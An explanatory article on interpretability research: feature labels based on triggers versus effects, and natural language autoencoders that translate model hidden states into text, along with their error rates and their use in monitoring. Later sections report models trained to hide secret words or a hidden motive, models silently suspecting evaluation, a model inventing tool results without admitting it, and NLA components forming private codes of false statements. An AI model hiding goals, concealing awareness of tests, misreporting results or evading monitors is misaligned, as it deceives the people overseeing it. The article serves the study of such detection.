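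This tests what triggers a component. A label like "bright pixel coming" might have scored well for some transistors in the games console, even though nothing in the chip connected them directly with brightness. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists explanations of what activates a component separately from explanations of its downstream effects.

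In 2023, Huang, Geiger and others tested OpenAI's descriptions by prediction and by intervention. For a neuron described as tracking years, for example, an intervention would test whether overwriting the neuron changes the year the model writes next. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that the neurons had no causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions.

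### Triggers and effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead based their descriptions on a feature's effects on the model's output. One of their methods multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final hidden state into a score for each word. This gives the words the feature would promote if it fed straight into the output. Another method amplifies the feature while the model reads random snippets of text, and records which words' scores change most. For both methods, a language model turns the list of words into a description.

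The researchers compared these descriptions with the usual kind on about 12,000 features and neurons from four models, using two tests. For the trigger test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated it more on average than the last five, which is a lenient standard. For the effect test, the researchers held the feature at a high value while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge model had to choose which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

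For features from the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, descriptions based on passages passed the effect test 49% of the time, and descriptions based on promoted words passed 57% of the time. The best combinations of the two reached about 66%. Descriptions based on passages did better on the trigger test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they passed it 86% of the time, compared with 71% and 74% for the two methods based on effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that the effect test is fairly noisy.

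In one of their examples, a feature is active mainly in passages about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Consider how two labels for this feature would probably do:

| Label | Trigger test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|
| "Competition in business" | Passes: a sentence about airlines cutting fares activates the feature | Fails: the judge looks for text about business and finds text about war |
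| "War" | Fails: a sentence about soldiers crossing a river leaves the feature inactive | Passes: the judge picks the text about war |

Together, the labels suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war where it fits in business writing, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". Neither label would have shown this alone.

The two kinds of description resemble the two sides of the dispute over the toad. Neander looks at what the cell responds to, and Millikan at the systems that act on its signal. But "promotes the word *war*" describes an effect, like "makes the toad snap", rather than a content, like "food". To derive a content from it as Millikan does, we would have to know under what conditions promoting "war" helped the model during training. Presumably it helped when the text described the kind of rivalry people call a war, but neither test checks this.

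A description based on the passages that activate a feature often differs from one based on the words the feature promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different but compatible aspects, and for another 23, the description based on promoted words was broader. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. In one of these pairs, the passages suggested notable places, organisations and events, while the promoted words were about self-reflection and purpose.

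Descriptions based on passages also depend on which passages the researchers collected. Some features are "dead", meaning nothing in the collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built new prompts for 1,850 such features, using the words each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the features from hidden states, often with a single word, but only 9% of those from the blocks of neurons between hidden states.

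A later paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), uses both kinds of evidence from the start, selecting neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

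### Translating a whole hidden state

A label describes one feature across many inputs, while other tools describe an entire hidden state at one point in one text. Some of these tools, called activation oracles, are language models trained to answer questions about hidden states. Researchers train them on questions whose answers are already known from the text, so it is hard to tell what the hidden state contributes. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) showed that on some tasks, the descriptions seemed to contain nothing that the model writing them couldn't have got directly from the input text.

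In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the translator, receives a hidden state in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the hidden state. The score is

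1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always answering with the average state),

where both errors are average squared distances from the true state. If the average state is off by 0.5 and the reconstruction by 0.15, for example, the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error and rewards the translator for descriptions that lead to a small one.

This score does not require readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote of the text leading up to each hidden state. This gives scores of 0.3 to 0.4. They then train on the score itself, with a penalty that keeps the translator close to its earlier style. This second stage raises the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

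Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a hidden state without being right about what the state does. They imagine a description that links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry", then adds that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the link to those words. If we replaced the rest with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction. An early result for a similar tool fits this objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts that the tool's descriptions picked out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same states better than the descriptions did.

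A description can also add true information without improving the score. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose a hidden state is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the reconstructor's output must also have length 1. If it outputs (1, 0), the squared errors for the four cases are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. A true description that rules out the last two cases halves the possibilities, but the remaining errors, 0 and 4, still average 2.

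False wording can earn a reward. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that translators and reconstructors developed private codes in an artificial setting where the researchers knew exactly what was true. These codes were made of false statements that the reconstruction depended on.

A translator could even score well by quoting the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained an NLA whose translator received the hidden states at 12 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words). It scored about 0.8. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, scored 0.64. This NLA's descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA.

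### How often the descriptions are wrong

Lek and colleagues checked the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. In one text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis and then gave two more surnames. Yet a judge model given only the descriptions picked a text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

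Both results can be true because the descriptions tend to get the subject right but invent details. An NLA given a passage about a dynasty may name a king of that dynasty whom the passage doesn't mention. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore advises reading descriptions for recurring themes and checking them with independent methods.

More training doesn't solve the problem. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstruction improved. Earlier work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues might have suggested the opposite, since they found that deleting true claims from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Lek and colleagues' own method, which also rewards the kind of information that the score above ignores, slowed the increase in unsupported claims.

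Bazzani and Mossing used a judge model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, but doing it only for the last 50 steps improved accuracy with little loss of detail. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to reconstruct the source text from the hidden state and another to answer questions about the reconstruction, which readers can inspect. This method recovered up to 17 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method, though recovering the text does not by itself show how the model being studied interpreted it.

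That difference also affects how to read the error rates. Lek and colleagues compared claims with the text, so a correct report that the model had silently jumped to a conclusion would count as unsupported. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* avoids calling even an implausible claim false, because the claim might still be true of the underlying computation. The high error rates show that one can't trust an individual claim about the text on its own. They don't directly measure how often claims about the model are wrong, and nobody can check those claims just by looking them up.

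### Use in monitoring

Anthropic uses NLAs despite these problems, for instance to examine new models before release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, people who read only the outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect hidden states directly.

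NLAs write hundreds of tokens for every hidden state they read, which limits their use. Anthropic considers them too compute-intensive for reading a long transcript token by token, or for monitoring a model on a large scale during its training. One way to reduce the compute is to average the hidden states over a stretch of text and translate the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that this works for some kinds of information but not others. In models trained to hide a secret word, the word showed up mostly at the start of the reply, so averaging diluted it. When a model had made up a fact, signs of this were present throughout the made-up passage, and averaging helped until the stretch became longer than the passage.

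### Reading the state or guessing from the text

A translator's description of a hidden state may report what the state represents, or it may be a conclusion the translator drew from clues in the state, since the translator is a capable language model. Similarly, a passenger who says that the car has half a tank of petrol may have looked at the gauge or worked it out from the distance driven since the last stop.

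One way to test whether a description draws on the hidden state is to use cases where researchers know the answer but the text doesn't reveal it. Bazzani and Mossing used 20 versions of the language model Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. Their translator came from the original Qwen3-8B, which had never learned the secrets, so when a description pointed to the right word, the information must have come from the hidden state. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) translated the difference between the hidden states of such models and their originals, and recovered the secret word for most of them.

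Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests is less conclusive. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, the period of a piece of prose, or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given translations of its own hidden states than when given the text. The hidden states may contain answers that Qwen can't report, or the translator may infer the answers from clues in those states. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone, so the text does contain such clues. Qwen's hidden state might record only that an essay leaves out articles, and the translator might infer that its writer grew up speaking Thai. In that case, the description would be true and useful without giving the state's content, much as a powerful probe can extract information that the network itself never extracts.

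In a third test, Bazzani and Mossing added directions for 58 concepts to Qwen's hidden states while it read unrelated text, then checked whether the descriptions mentioned the concepts. They left out xylophones because adding that direction didn't make Qwen talk about them. The ordinary NLA reads layer 24, but it picked up the concepts more reliably when given states from layers 12 or 18. Since the text contained no hint of the concept, a correct description can't be a guess from context. The test shows that the translator can detect a concept, but not that the model would have used the concept in that way without the researchers' intervention.

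Interventions can test what a model's hidden state does. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld treat as the standard to meet, researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's feature for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried something similar with an NLA. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's hidden state. The model dropped "rabbit", and its most common new endings were "mouse" and "house", but the method worked only about half the time.

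This is good evidence that the direction affects the rhyme, but weaker evidence that the original state contained a plan. A direction can steer the output even if the model doesn't normally use it that way, as parasite features do. Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about another experiment, where changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description changed which answers the model gave. The altered state might have been a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers, and the edit would have affected all three in the same way.

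The same uncertainty affects the most widely reported use of NLAs, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Descriptions suggested such suspicion on 26% of the problems in a standard coding test and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations. More realistic prompts lowered the rate. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only registers artificial wording or the format of a test would behave the same way. This is the problem of the cell in the visual cortex that might represent an edge, a boundary or a bit of texture. It can be addressed in the same way, by using prompts that are artificial but aren't tests, and tests that don't look artificial.

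A description that captures a state's role should help predict what the model would do in other circumstances. Two tests of this gave discouraging results. In Bazzani and Mossing's test, Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. The aim was to tell from the description whether the mark had caused Qwen's wrong answer or Qwen would have given it anyway. Neither longer training nor an improved NLA raised the score above its level after the first 100 training steps. In Anthropic research published the same year, a model had to judge whether a change to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders gave it no advantage over reading the transcript alone.

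NLAs did better at finding a hidden motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. According to Anthropic, an automated investigator with an NLA identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for investigators without one. The researchers know the correct answer in this case, and it doesn't appear in the conversations. But the investigator also questions the model, so its success doesn't show that any particular description is accurate.

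Cases where the model is mistaken are especially informative, because a description that matches the mistake rather than the text probably reflects what the model represents internally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a case like this in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The message did not support this, so a careful reader of the text would not have written it, but it fit the model's Russian reply. One message mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions also led them to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages.

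Made-up facts are of limited use for testing these descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases like "mock license records". Qwen may well have represented the records as fake. But the transcript also showed that the tool had failed, so a translator could have inferred that the records were fake from traces of the failure in the hidden state.

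Even in the Russian case, the translator may have made the model's mistake independently, from the same clues. An NLA's translator starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it may have inherited the same tendency to attribute English messages to Russian speakers. A translator built from a different model would not share that tendency. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tried this by having Ministral describe Llama 3's hidden states, and concluded that the approach needs more work. The secret-word experiments suggest an easier test, in which researchers would train a false belief into a copy of a model, translate the copy's hidden states with a translator made from the original, and check whether the false belief appears in the descriptions.
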